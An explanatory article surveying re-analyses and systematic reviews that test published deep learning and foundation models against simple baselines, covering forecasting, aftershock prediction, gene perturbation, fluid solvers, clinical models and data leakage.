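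There were exceptions, depending on the measure. When Wen and colleagues scored the whole range of outcomes that a model predicted, TimesFM-2.5, the predecessor of TimesFM-3, ranked behind ARIMA. Toto did very well on that measure but had the worst average rank of all twelve methods on squared error. Chronos-2, which leads three older benchmarks with fixed test sets, ranked near the bottom of the foundation models. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed benchmarks mislead. Their own weekly results weaken that argument, because the lead shifted back and forth among several models, including Chronos-2, over four weeks, which is too short a period to rank them.

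### Failing at simple growth

Averages over many series can hide failures on easy ones. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 kinds of simple synthetic series, including straight lines, sine waves and exponential growth. All three models tended to underestimate exponential growth. Once the growth rate is known, the one-layer linear model can forecast a series that grows 5% per step with one weight for each step ahead, because the value $h$ steps ahead is $1.05^h$ times the last one. The study did not include TimesFM-3.

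After further training on exponential series alone, Chronos-2's errors on them fell by more than half. This ruled out the researchers' initial suspicion that rescaling the inputs, which most of these models do, makes the growth impossible to recover. When they trained it on all 28 kinds of series at once, its typical error fell by only about 5%. They think the design may be limiting it, though they concede that longer training might help.

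All three models also made poor use of leading indicators. On the Delaware River, a rise in the water level upstream reaches a second gauge about 14 hours later. Giving the upstream readings to a linear model with 840 parameters cut its error at the second gauge from 8.82 to 6.69. The same readings cut Chronos-2's error only from 7.16 to 6.74, so it lost its large lead over the linear model and the two were practically level.

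Design choices that improve benchmark scores may contribute to such blind spots. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) compares the original Chronos with Chronos-Bolt, a successor that does better on standard benchmarks. Chronos-Bolt groups readings into patches of 16, which makes it miss rapid fluctuations, and its training objective pulls forecasts toward the middle of the possible outcomes. Both changes suit smooth, noisy business data, but the original Chronos is more accurate on chaotic systems.

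### Sorting text

The usual simple baseline for text classification first turns each document into a list of word weights. A word's weight is the number of times it appears in the document multiplied by $\ln(N/n_w)$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. A word found in 10 of 1,000 documents gets 4.6 per appearance, and a word found in all of them gets zero. A support vector machine then finds the boundary that separates the two classes of document with the widest margin.

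In 2017 the software engineering researchers Wei Fu and Tim Menzies reported that a carefully tuned support vector machine rivaled a deep network on such a task with a fraction of the computation. *How Low Can You Go?* includes a case in which an older method, the same combination of word weights and a support vector machine, beat a deep network at predicting project effort.

An even simpler method can sometimes replace the support vector machine. In *Can AI be Easy?*, Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) tested a 30-line filter that finds relevant papers for literature reviews. It scores each paper by comparing its words with word frequencies in each class, and improves as the reader labels more papers. On three of four collections, it found as many relevant papers as an established tool based on a support vector machine, using about a third of the labels. On the fourth, it improved faster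 at first but never caught up.

These results support trying a simple classifier, but they provide little evidence about today's language models. The 2017 study predates those models, and the filter was compared only with another simple method. Both studies also come from Menzies's group, which has long argued for simplicity. Menzies and colleagues limit their claims to a narrow range of software engineering problems, and they expect tasks such as translation and summarization to need models trained on vast amounts of data.

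A prompted language model changes the trade-off because it can sort documents without any labeled examples. Suppose a small classifier needs 1,000 labels at 50 cents each, and a language model costs a tenth of a cent per document. At these invented prices, the classifier becomes cheaper overall only after half a million documents, if the two are equally accurate. Checking their accuracy still requires labeled test documents, and a team that has labeled a few hundred for this purpose could train a simple classifier on some of them at almost no extra expense.

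### The worst case and the average

In the median scenario of the simulation, TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA were only about 2% apart. In their worst scenarios, ARIMA had more than twice the error of the best method, while TimesFM-3 had less than a third more. Ebrahim and colleagues later added more methods, including four other foundation models. Automatic ARIMA was then the best method in eight of the 36 scenarios and TimesFM-2.5 in seven, and no other method, including TimesFM-3, was the best in more than six. TimesFM-3 was still the only foundation model with a small worst-case error relative to the best method. In their worst scenarios, the other four had 2.18 to 3.06 times the best method's error, compared with 2.22 times for ARIMA.

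Whether to prefer a safe method depends on how many series there are and whether anyone can check them. A power company with one important series and ten years of monthly data can have an analyst check that an ARIMA model fits. If its data resemble the seasonal series in the simulation, it would lose about a fifth of its accuracy by using TimesFM-3 instead. A retailer with 10,000 products, many with short histories, cannot check every forecast and doesn't know in advance which conventional method will fail on which product.

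The seasonal naive rule, the simplest method in the table, had the largest worst ratio, which goes against the critics' assumption that simpler systems are sturdier. But the test measured failures across different kinds of series, and a model that forecasts many kinds well may still fail when one of them changes. TimesFM-3 also lost its advantage at longer range. Between 25 and 48 steps ahead, its worst ratio was 1.80, against 1.41 for automatic ARIMA, even with the series that flatten out excluded. On the longest of those series, which stayed near 200, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128.

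The ratios also depend on the baseline. In one variation, the researchers did not give the conventional methods the cycle length and made them test for seasonality instead. ARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about level with TimesFM-3's 1.55, although ARIMA had not become more accurate. The naive rule had been the best method on the shortest series because it was given the cycle length. Without it, the rule did worse, so the other methods looked better by comparison.

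The retailer would also need a separate license to use TimesFM-3, because Google released the model's weights for noncommercial use only. TimesFM-2.5 is free for commercial use, but its worst ratio in the simulation was 2.18.

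## Published deep learning results checked against simple baselines

Researchers doing a re-analysis start from one published result and test a simple method on the same task, whereas benchmark organizers choose the data and run every method themselves. The best-known example concerns aftershocks, the smaller earthquakes that follow a large one (the mainshock). Seismologists have good formulas for how large aftershocks get and how quickly they die away, but forecasting where they will strike is harder.

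DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained a deep network to predict where aftershocks would occur, using data on 199 mainshocks worldwide. They divided the area around each mainshock into grid cells and estimated how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock at each one. The network used these estimates to predict whether a cell would have at least one aftershock. Its AUC on test data was 0.849. The Coulomb stress change, probably the most widely used criterion, scored 0.583, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Nature published the paper and ran a news story headlined "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

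### Two parameters against 13,451

The network had 12 inputs and six layers of 50 units. The first layer needs 12 × 50 weights and 50 constants, or 650 parameters. Each of the next five layers needs 2,550, and the output needs 51, for a total of 13,451. The inputs were the absolute values of six components of the stress change and the negatives of those values. The negatives add no information, because a unit can already give any input a negative weight.

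Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, first reproduced the network's score. They then tried logistic regression on a single input, the sum $x$ of the six sizes:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1\log_{10}x)}}.$$

This model has two fitted parameters, and its AUC was also 0.85. Next they dropped the stress estimates, which rest on uncertain assumptions about the rock, and used only the distance $r$ from the cell to the rupture and the average slip $d$ of the fault, both in meters:

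$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(10.18-2.32\log_{10}r+1.16\log_{10}d)}}.$$

If the fault slipped by 1 meter, a cell 10 km away gets $10.18-2.32\times4=0.90$, which gives $p=0.71$. A cell 100 km away gets 0.19.

| Model | Inputs | Fitted parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | 1 | none | 0.58 |
| Deep network | 12 | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on total stress change | 1 | 2 | 0.85 |
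| Logistic regression on distance and slip | 2 | 3 | 0.86 |

The values of $p$ are useful for ranking cells but are far too high as probabilities, because the training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks. In the test data, only 5.4% of the cells that the network rated above 0.5 had an aftershock. The figure for the logistic regressions was also 5.4%.

Nature published the comment in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, with a reply from Brendan Meade, the original paper's senior author. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), Meade wrote that the close match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper". That is fair, since the 2018 paper had reported that a few simple stress measures explained most of the network's predictions. But the same team had already published AUCs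 of about 0.85 for those measures in 2017, so that was the right baseline for the network's accuracy, and the network did not improve on it.

Even the 0.58 for Coulomb stress may be too low. Mignan suggests in *Forecasting aftershocks* (2019) that it would also reach about 0.85 if the calculation assumed that the mainshock relieves all the stress in the region. He calls this speculation and had not redone the analysis.

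Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, had separately argued that the paper's results were affected by leakage. One of his reasons was that the network scored higher on the test data than on its training data. This is unusual and a warning sign, though it could also happen if the test earthquakes were easier to predict. Shah writes in *Stand Up for Best Practices*, on the website Towards Data Science, that Nature declined to correct the paper because its main concern was insight into the natural world, not algorithm design. DeVries and Meade told the journal that his concerns had no scientific foundation. If leakage did inflate the network's score, the comparison is worse for the network, because the formula that matched it has only two parameters, too few to memorize the data.

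Mignan attributes the tie to the researchers having turned a map into a table. The network received each cell separately, as one of 131,000 rows of 12 numbers, so it could not learn patterns that stretch across neighboring cells. Even a small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs, compared with 12 here. Mignan and Broccardo favor deep learning for raw recordings of seismic waves.

### What happened next in earthquake forecasting

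Missing baselines were common in earthquake prediction research. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) covers 77 papers that used neural networks for this task. Nearly all reported positive results, but only 47% compared the network with any baseline. Most of those baselines were other machine learning methods, which may not have been tuned as carefully.

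Later work on the timing of earthquakes used a much stronger comparison, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. It sets the expected rate of earthquakes at time $t$ to a constant background rate plus a contribution from every earlier earthquake:

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_j<t}k(m_j)\,g(t-t_j).$$

In ETAS, a standard statistical model of earthquakes, each earthquake raises the expected rate of later ones by an amount that grows with its magnitude and shrinks as time passes. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, 2024) tested five neural models against ETAS and found that none outperformed it. The benchmark previously used to develop such models had data leakage and left out the largest earthquake sequence in the region it covered.

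Neural networks have since proved useful in combination with the conventional model. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) feed the ETAS calculation into a network that also takes in the times and magnitudes of the last 20 earthquakes. On five earthquake catalogs, mostly covering California, the combination predicted the timing of earthquakes above magnitude 3 better than ETAS alone or a purely neural model, provided that the input included the smallest earthquakes available. It did not consistently improve predictions of magnitude.

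### Recommender systems

In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach tried to reproduce recent neural recommender systems, which predict what a person will want to buy or watch. They managed to reproduce seven, and Ellington and colleagues report that simpler heuristics could often outperform six of those. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) finds that researchers still compared a newer family of recommenders with untuned baselines. Some also restricted the size of the numerical descriptions that the baselines could learn for each user and item. None of the papers it examined came with the code for its baseline results.

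*Rethink the Role of Deep Learning towards Large-scale Quantum Systems* reports that simpler machine learning models often predicted the properties of quantum systems as well as or better than deep ones when both were trained with the same quantum resources.

### Adding up the effects of two genes

The most thorough re-analysis is in genetics. Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and measure how the activity of every other gene in the cell changes. The roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, too many to test, so a model that could predict the effect of an untested change would be useful. Several groups have pre-trained foundation models on the gene activity of millions of individual cells, partly in the hope of predicting these effects.

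Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested how well seven deep models predict the effects of changing gene activity. Five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), and the other two were GEARS and CPA. Because scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, the researchers added a linear step to turn their outputs into predictions. The data came from an experiment on leukemia cells that raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers fine-tuned the models on all 100 single-gene changes and 62 of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

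The main baseline was a sum:

$$\hat{y}^{A+B}=y^A+y^B-y^{\varnothing}.$$

Here $y^A$ is the measured activity of every gene after raising gene A alone, $y^B$ is the same for gene B, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the activity in untreated cells. If some other gene has an activity of 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 after raising A and 2.5 after raising B, the prediction for both together is $3.0+2.5-2.0=3.5$. The measurements are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the effects. If A doubles a gene's activity and B triples it, the rule predicts six times the original. The rule has no fitted parameters and doesn't use the 62 training pairs.

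All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule, whether the researchers scored them on the 1,000 most active genes or on other sets of genes.

The additive rule cannot predict interactions, which especially interest biologists and occur when the joint effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. The data contained 5,035 interactions out of a possible 124,000, and none of the networks found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. In most of these interactions the joint effect falls short of the sum, and so does a prediction of no change. The networks also mostly predicted interactions of this kind. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were even more rarely correct.

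A second task was to predict the effect of changing a single gene that was not changed in the training data. The simplest baseline always predicts the average result of all the changes in the training data. No deep model consistently beat this average or a small linear model. The best method was a linear model that used a description of each genetic change learned from the same kind of experiment in a different cell line. Pre-training therefore helped when the earlier data measured the same kind of change, but pre-training on large collections of ordinary cells gave only a small benefit.

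Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took unusual care to treat the deep models fairly. They asked the original developers to review the code, and kept the original version when a correction from CPA's developers made CPA's results worse. They also gave UCE and scBERT some information from the test data, even though this might give those models an advantage. However, they mostly used default settings, limited fine-tuning to three days and tested only four data sets. The earlier comparisons were weaker still. In the paper that introduced scGPT, the linear baseline apparently predicted no change for any gene it had not seen.

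Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), researchers at the drug company Pfizer, report similar results in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. The training average beat both GEARS and scGPT across all genes, but the differences were not statistically significant on the 20 genes that changed most. The researchers also found that a popular version of one data set labeled some altered cells as untreated. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used data from the same source for their single-gene test, so that test may contain the same error. Their test on pairs used different data.

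### A dispute about how to score the predictions

The main reply came from Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They argue that the deep models looked bad largely because the usual error measures are poor at distinguishing good predictions from useless ones. They test a measure by comparing its scores for a prediction known to be good and one known to be uninformative. A well-calibrated measure gives the two very different scores.

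Squared error can be nearly the same for a model that predicts a real effect correctly and a baseline that predicts no effect. Suppose that changing one gene shifts 10 of 1,000 other genes by one unit each. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 10. A model that gets all ten shifts exactly right but is off by 0.1 on each of the other 990 genes has a total squared error of 9.9.

Across 14 data sets and 13 measures, Miller and colleagues found that squared error was often poorly calibrated, as was a standard correlation score that compares the predicted and actual changes from untreated cells. Measures that gave more weight to the important genes, or that ranked predictions, were better calibrated. On those measures, the deep models beat the average, the linear model and the prediction of no change, but they beat the additive rule only in some cases. The reply is so much stronger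 on single genes than on pairs, where the original finding largely holds.

In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) trace the trouble with the correlation score to the fact that altered cells tend to differ from untreated ones in similar ways, whichever gene the experimenters changed. In one data set, 46% of altered cells were in the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of untreated cells. A model can score well by learning this shared response. Suppose a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 7 in the average altered cell and 7.5 after a particular change. A model that always predicts the average altered cell gives a shift of 2 from untreated cells, close to the true shift of 2.5. If shifts are measured from the average altered cell instead, the same model predicts zero when the true shift is 0.5.

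Systema, their evaluation framework, makes that second comparison. On ten data sets, the average had matched or beaten the deep models under the usual scores. When the researchers changed the reference point, every method scored poorly on unseen genes, with scGPT marginally ahead. After fine-tuning, scGPT was also the only model that did well above chance (AUC 0.73) at identifying which changes would make a cell's chromosomes unstable, so it had learned a little biology beyond the shared response. Viñas Torné and colleagues also suggest that squared error may be a more robust measure, because it does not depend on untreated cells. Miller and colleagues, who also criticize the old measures, consider it badly calibrated.

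In November 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested newer models in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*. They examined a design called STATE, in which a pre-trained encoder describes the untreated cells and a second network, the decoder, predicts how they will change. They combined the decoder with three different encoders and compared each version with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, given the same inputs as the decoder. The scores are correlations averaged over four cell lines, so 1 is perfect. "Unfamiliar" refers to changes whose effects did not resemble any in the training data.

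| Encoder | Network, all test cases | Ridge, all test cases | Network, unfamiliar | Ridge, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-600M | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |

The training average scored 0.257 overall and 0.073 on unfamiliar cases. The newer networks clearly beat it on the full test set but stayed within about 0.04 of ridge regression, and on unfamiliar cases they did worse than ridge regression. For example, they predicted the effect of the gene RPL6 well because the training data contained several genes with a similar role, but they failed on SNAPC5, which had no close counterpart.

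The ridge regression is less simple than it looks, because its inputs include the network's own learned descriptions of each genetic change. Zhang and colleagues used the correlation from untreated cells that Miller and colleagues reject, so their results can't settle that argument. They also report that the distance between a predicted response and the nearest response in the training data is a good guide to how far to trust the prediction. Users can calculate this distance before running any experiment.

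As of late 2026, the two camps have not agreed. In an April review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) still say that foundation models for single cells often do not outperform simpler approaches. The evidence supports this claim for pairs of genes, where the additive rule remains very hard to beat. For single genes, the result depends on the measure used, and the newest networks have at best a small lead over linear models with access to the same information.

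### Baselines written by a language model

Checks like these take months of expert work on each topic, while the number of papers keeps growing. Submissions to the ICLR machine learning conference rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026. Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the missing baselines. They collected 36 prediction tasks from open-access papers that presented new deep learning methods in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. The tasks range from predicting the strength of composite materials to predicting how tightly drugs bind to proteins.

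For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data, the test inputs without their answers, and a task description. It could write one program and run it once, for up to 30 minutes, on four CPU cores with no GPU. It had no internet access and no pre-trained networks. The researchers repeated this five times per task and used the median result.

They call their measure simple baseline strength:

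$$\text{strength}=\frac{M_{\text{baseline}}-M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}}-M_{\text{trivial}}},$$

where each $M$ is a score on the test data. Suppose the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the published network 0.90 and Claude's baseline 0.88. The network's gain over the trivial predictor is 0.40 and the baseline's is 0.38, so the strength is $0.38/0.40=0.95$. A strength of 1 means that the baseline matched the network, and zero means that it did no better than the trivial predictor. Hand had used the same calculation on the Pima records.

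The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because strength was low on a few tasks. The baseline matched or beat the published score on 12 tasks. Of the 180 attempts, 23 crashed without producing predictions. Counting those as zero would lower the mean to 79.6% but leave the median unchanged.

On the other 24 tasks the published network kept its lead. A baseline with a high strength can still have a much larger error than the network, as in Hand's image-segment example. In one paper on predicting the energies of carbon-chain molecules, the trivial predictor's typical error was 11.2 and the network's was 0.25. A baseline with a strength of 95% would have an error of about 0.80, more than three times the network's. That difference could determine whether a prediction is useful to a chemist. By contrast, the published method for predicting how fast enzymes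 work explained only 21% of the variation, so a model would not have to be very good to match it.

The baselines were also not necessarily simple, since the instructions asked only for "a reasonable baseline model". Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The study therefore shows that a model that takes little effort to build often comes close to a published network's score, but it doesn't show how often linear regression would. Where a small network written in one attempt matches an elaborate one, the comparison casts doubt on the elaborate design but not on neural networks in general.

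Claude could also see the score it had to beat in at least 23 of the 36 tasks, because the task descriptions stated the published result. This probably mattered little, because knowing the target does not reveal the answers to the test cases, and each attempt had only one run. A more serious worry is that Claude might have read the papers or seen the data during its own training. Ellington and colleagues tested this by giving it less information on a separate set of nine tasks. Removing the text of the paper lowered the median strength only from 0.88 to 0.82, while removing the training data lowered it to 0.17. If Claude had mainly been remembering answers, removing the data should have lowered the median much less.

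Six tasks had a strength below 0.5: two on molecular energies and one each on catalysts, DNA binding, the location of proteins in cells and mutations that alter gene activity. Their inputs were raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or atomic coordinates, which tend to suit deep networks. The ban on pre-trained networks may have hurt the baselines there too. But raw input can't be the whole explanation, because baselines did about as well as the published networks on several other tasks of this kind, including predicting how RNA folds. At least one attempt also crashed on each of the six tasks, and on two of them only two attempts produced a score.

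More computing time might narrow these gaps. On the nine tasks, letting Claude revise its program for five hours raised the mean strength from 0.88 to 0.96. The difference was not statistically significant, and in the longer runs Claude could read published scores that the researchers had hidden in the shorter runs.

Ellington and colleagues compared each baseline with the paper's published number instead of rerunning the network. In 13 tasks, the original researchers had tested on several splits of the data but reported a single figure, while the baseline ran on only one split. Some of the 12 wins and some of the narrow losses could therefore be due to an easier or harder split.

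### Which papers get checked

All 36 tasks use data that the original researchers had made public, and Ellington and colleagues say that their sample does not represent the literature as a whole. This could bias the result in either direction. Researchers who share their data may also be more careful with baselines, in which case the literature as a whole is worse than the sample suggests. Or public data may be easier to predict from with standard tools, in which case it is better.

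Ellington and colleagues did avoid a second problem, that critics usually pick their targets, by choosing the tasks without looking at any baseline's result. Mignan, by contrast, took up the aftershock paper because six layers seemed excessive for a pattern that seismologists already knew to be simple, and he was right. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues chose a task on which other researchers were already reporting that simple baselines did well. Both choices were reasonable, but a critic who starts from a suspicious result will find more failures than one who picks papers at random, and a critic who finds that the network does beat the baseline has much less to publish.

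The six recommenders out of seven and the 12 tasks out of 36 are therefore poor estimates of how often published gains would disappear. The second figure is better, but it covers only prominent journals and problems that fit on a small computer. Outsiders cannot check many of the models that banks and hospitals use, because they were built on private records.

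## Systematic reviews: weak comparisons and leaked test data

In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance which kinds of papers to include, try to find all of them, and check each one against the same criteria. This keeps critics from picking their targets and lets reviewers estimate how common a fault is across a literature. The drawback is that reviewers usually read the papers without rerunning the models.

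### Solving the equations of fluid flow

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of a fluid vary across space and time. Standard programs solve them by dividing space into a grid and calculating forward in small steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have used supervised learning to train neural networks on the output of these programs, hoping to get answers faster. Some have reported speedups of a thousandfold or more.

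In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked claims that learned solvers beat standard ones on fluid problems. They searched the publications of 258 researchers, followed citations of two key papers, and found 358 candidate papers. Of these, 82 compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard one on a fluid problem, and all 82 used neural networks. In 76 of them, researchers claimed to beat the standard method. In four they reported doing worse, and in two the results were similar or mixed.

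McGreivy and Hakim's two rules for a fair comparison are that the methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and that the standard solver must be efficient for that equation. Researchers often broke the first rule by timing their network against the very precise solver that had produced its training data. The same solver could run orders of magnitude faster on a coarser grid, so a speedup measured this way may reflect only lower accuracy.

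One of the most cited papers in the review reported that a network took 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 for a standard solver. But the solver used a grid of 256 × 256 cells, while the network's data had only 64 × 64. When McGreivy and Hakim ran a different solver at matching accuracy, a claimed speedup of up to a thousandfold fell to about sevenfold, even with the network on a GPU and the solver on a laptop CPU.

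Of the 76 papers claiming a win, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful and 14 passed, although McGreivy and Hakim gave a pass whenever they were unsure. They also reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, which beat the network in seven. In one of those seven, a reported 12-fold speedup became a 35- to 500-fold slowdown.

These ratings depend partly on the judgment of two specialists in standard solvers, who wrote to the researchers behind every paper and received 15 replies. Six replies disagreed with their assessment, and the specialists changed six of the 76 entries as a result. Even if a few more ratings are wrong, weak baselines would still be the norm in this field.

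Speed also has to pay for the cost of building the network. If $C$ is the time spent generating data and training, $t_B$ the time the standard solver needs for one run at the same accuracy, and $s$ the speedup, then the network breaks even after

$$N=\frac{C}{t_B(1-1/s)}$$

runs. Suppose that $C$ is 100 hours, a standard run takes one minute and the network is 1,000 times faster. It breaks even after about 6,000 runs. If a better solver cuts the speedup to seven, each run saves only 0.36 seconds, and the network needs a million runs to break even.

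### Results that go unreported

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers underreport negative results. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative results, and none gave only negative results. The high share of positive results could come from publication bias, where researchers never write up failures or journals reject them, or from outcome reporting bias, where researchers leave unfavorable outcomes out of the papers they publish.

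To isolate the second cause, they used physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which are trained on the equation itself with a loss that penalizes outputs that violate it. PINNs are well known for usually being far slower than standard solvers. In a sample of 60 PINN papers, five mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard solvers.

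This contrast (8% against 80%) exaggerates the bias, because papers had to compare speeds to be included in the group of 76 but not in the PINN group. Only seven of the PINN papers compared speeds, and five of them did so in the abstract, which is close to the rate among the winners. Better evidence of bias is that the other 53 did not report a speed comparison, although their researchers had run a standard solver themselves to check accuracy and must have seen how long it took.

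In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (2025), McGreivy describes trying a PINN on a simple equation from plasma physics as a doctoral student in 2019. Its answers were far from correct until he had tuned it extensively, and on slightly harder equations no amount of tuning worked. A friend at another university had run into the same trouble. McGreivy presented his results only as a poster at an obscure conference. He later noticed that the researchers who introduced PINNs had observed that settings could work for one equation and fail for another, but had shown no failures.

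He also writes that he moved into AI mainly for the salaries, job prospects and prestige. One account is not enough to tell how common such motives are, but his is consistent with the career advantages that Hao and colleagues measured across the natural sciences.

Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven physics simulations, is less pessimistic. He replied that neural networks might do better on complex industrial problems. His solver was one of the seven that lost to a stronger baseline, but the ten reruns covered simple one- and two-dimensional cases, so they don't refute his claim.

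### Predicting illness

Medical researchers often compare logistic regression with newer methods on the same patients. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, screened 927 articles from 2016 and 2017 and kept 71 that made this comparison for a yes-or-no outcome. They excluded studies that made predictions from images. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors.

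Christodoulou and colleagues checked each comparison for five problems. One was a flawed or unclear test procedure, such as choosing a model's settings on data that included the test patients. The other four were kinds of unequal treatment:

- selecting variables in advance for only one method
- handling continuous measurements differently
- giving the methods different predictors
- correcting for rare outcomes in only one method

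They measured the gap between methods on the scale $\ln(\text{AUC}/(1-\text{AUC}))$, because AUC itself cannot go above 1.

In the 137 comparisons with at least one problem, machine learning's logit(AUC) was 0.34 higher on average, enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. In the 145 comparisons with no problems, the average difference was 0.00.

The margin of error around that zero ran from −0.18 to 0.18, so either side could have a modest advantage. CatBoost's lead over logistic regression in the credit study is about 0.18 on the same scale. The high-risk group also includes comparisons that were only poorly described, because an unclear answer counted as a problem. The review provides very little evidence about deep learning, because only three of the 26 studies that used neural networks clearly used more than one hidden layer.

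More recent reviews disagree, partly because they compare machine learning with different things:

- *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) reports no significant difference.
- *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025), on predicting which stroke patients will gain nothing from having a clot removed, gives an average AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The range was far wider for machine learning (0.65 to 0.98, against 0.78 to 0.87).
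- *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* (2025) favors machine learning by 0.88 to 0.79 in predicting deaths among heart attack patients after a procedure to open their arteries.
- *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention* (2024), on the same procedure, finds a marginal advantage for machine learning, but every study it covers had a high risk of bias.

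The two heart reviews compared machine learning with established risk scores, which are fixed formulas fitted to earlier patients. A logistic regression fitted to the same patients as the new model would be a stronger baseline. The review that found the large gap used only four studies of mortality, and it counted logistic regression as machine learning.

Deep learning is more common in studies of how long cancer patients survive. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (2025) covers 196 such studies, 83 of which used deep learning. It reports that machine learning predicted survival better for every type of cancer except cervical, but the studies did not consistently include a conventional model for comparison.

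Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, conclude that no method is best for all clinical tabular datasets. They think logistic regression is often suitable because these datasets tend to be small and noisy, with few predictors. They expect more improvement from better data than from more complex models.

### Eight kinds of leakage

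A strong baseline doesn't help if leakage has inflated the test scores. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Reporting accuracy on the patients used for training |
| Preparing all the data together | Filling in missing values before splitting the records |
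| Choosing features on all the data | Keeping the measurements that best predict the outcome, test patients included |
| Duplicates | The same record in both training and test data |
| Illegitimate features | Using blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Leakage from the future | Training on data from later dates than the test data |
| Related samples | Tissue images from one patient on both sides of the split |
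| Unrepresentative test data | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism |

Filling in missing values before splitting the data can be a harmless form of leakage. Suppose some of the 768 Pima women have no glucose reading, and a researcher fills each gap with the average of all the recorded readings before splitting off the 256 test women. This is technically leakage because the test women's readings affect the average, but the average from the 512 training women alone would be almost the same.

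Leakage is more serious if missing readings are filled in using the diagnosis. Suppose women who developed diabetes are given the average reading of other diabetic women, 141.3, and everyone else is given 110.0. A boosted tree can learn that nearly everyone with a reading of exactly 141.3 is diabetic, and so classify almost every test woman with a missing reading correctly. If 30% of readings are missing and the model classifies 75% of the other women correctly, its test accuracy is $0.7\times0.75+0.3\times1.00=82.5\%$. A new patient has no diagnosis yet, so her missing reading cannot be filled in this way. If the model classifies 65% of such patients correctly, its accuracy on new patients overall is 72%.

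The same leak helps logistic regression less, because the model has to treat 141.3 as only slightly higher than 141. With the invented weights from the first diabetes example, a woman with that reading and a body mass index of 32 gets a 46% probability of diabetes, so the model would still predict that she stays healthy.

The remedy is to split the records first, calculate the fill-in values from the women in the training set without using their diagnoses, and apply those values to both the training and test sets.

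### How widespread it is

By 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan had found 22 papers reporting leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. Their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies by its last update in May 2024. The largest entry is a review of legal research that found problems in 156 of 171 studies. Other reviews found problems in all 17 satellite imaging studies and 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry studies they examined.

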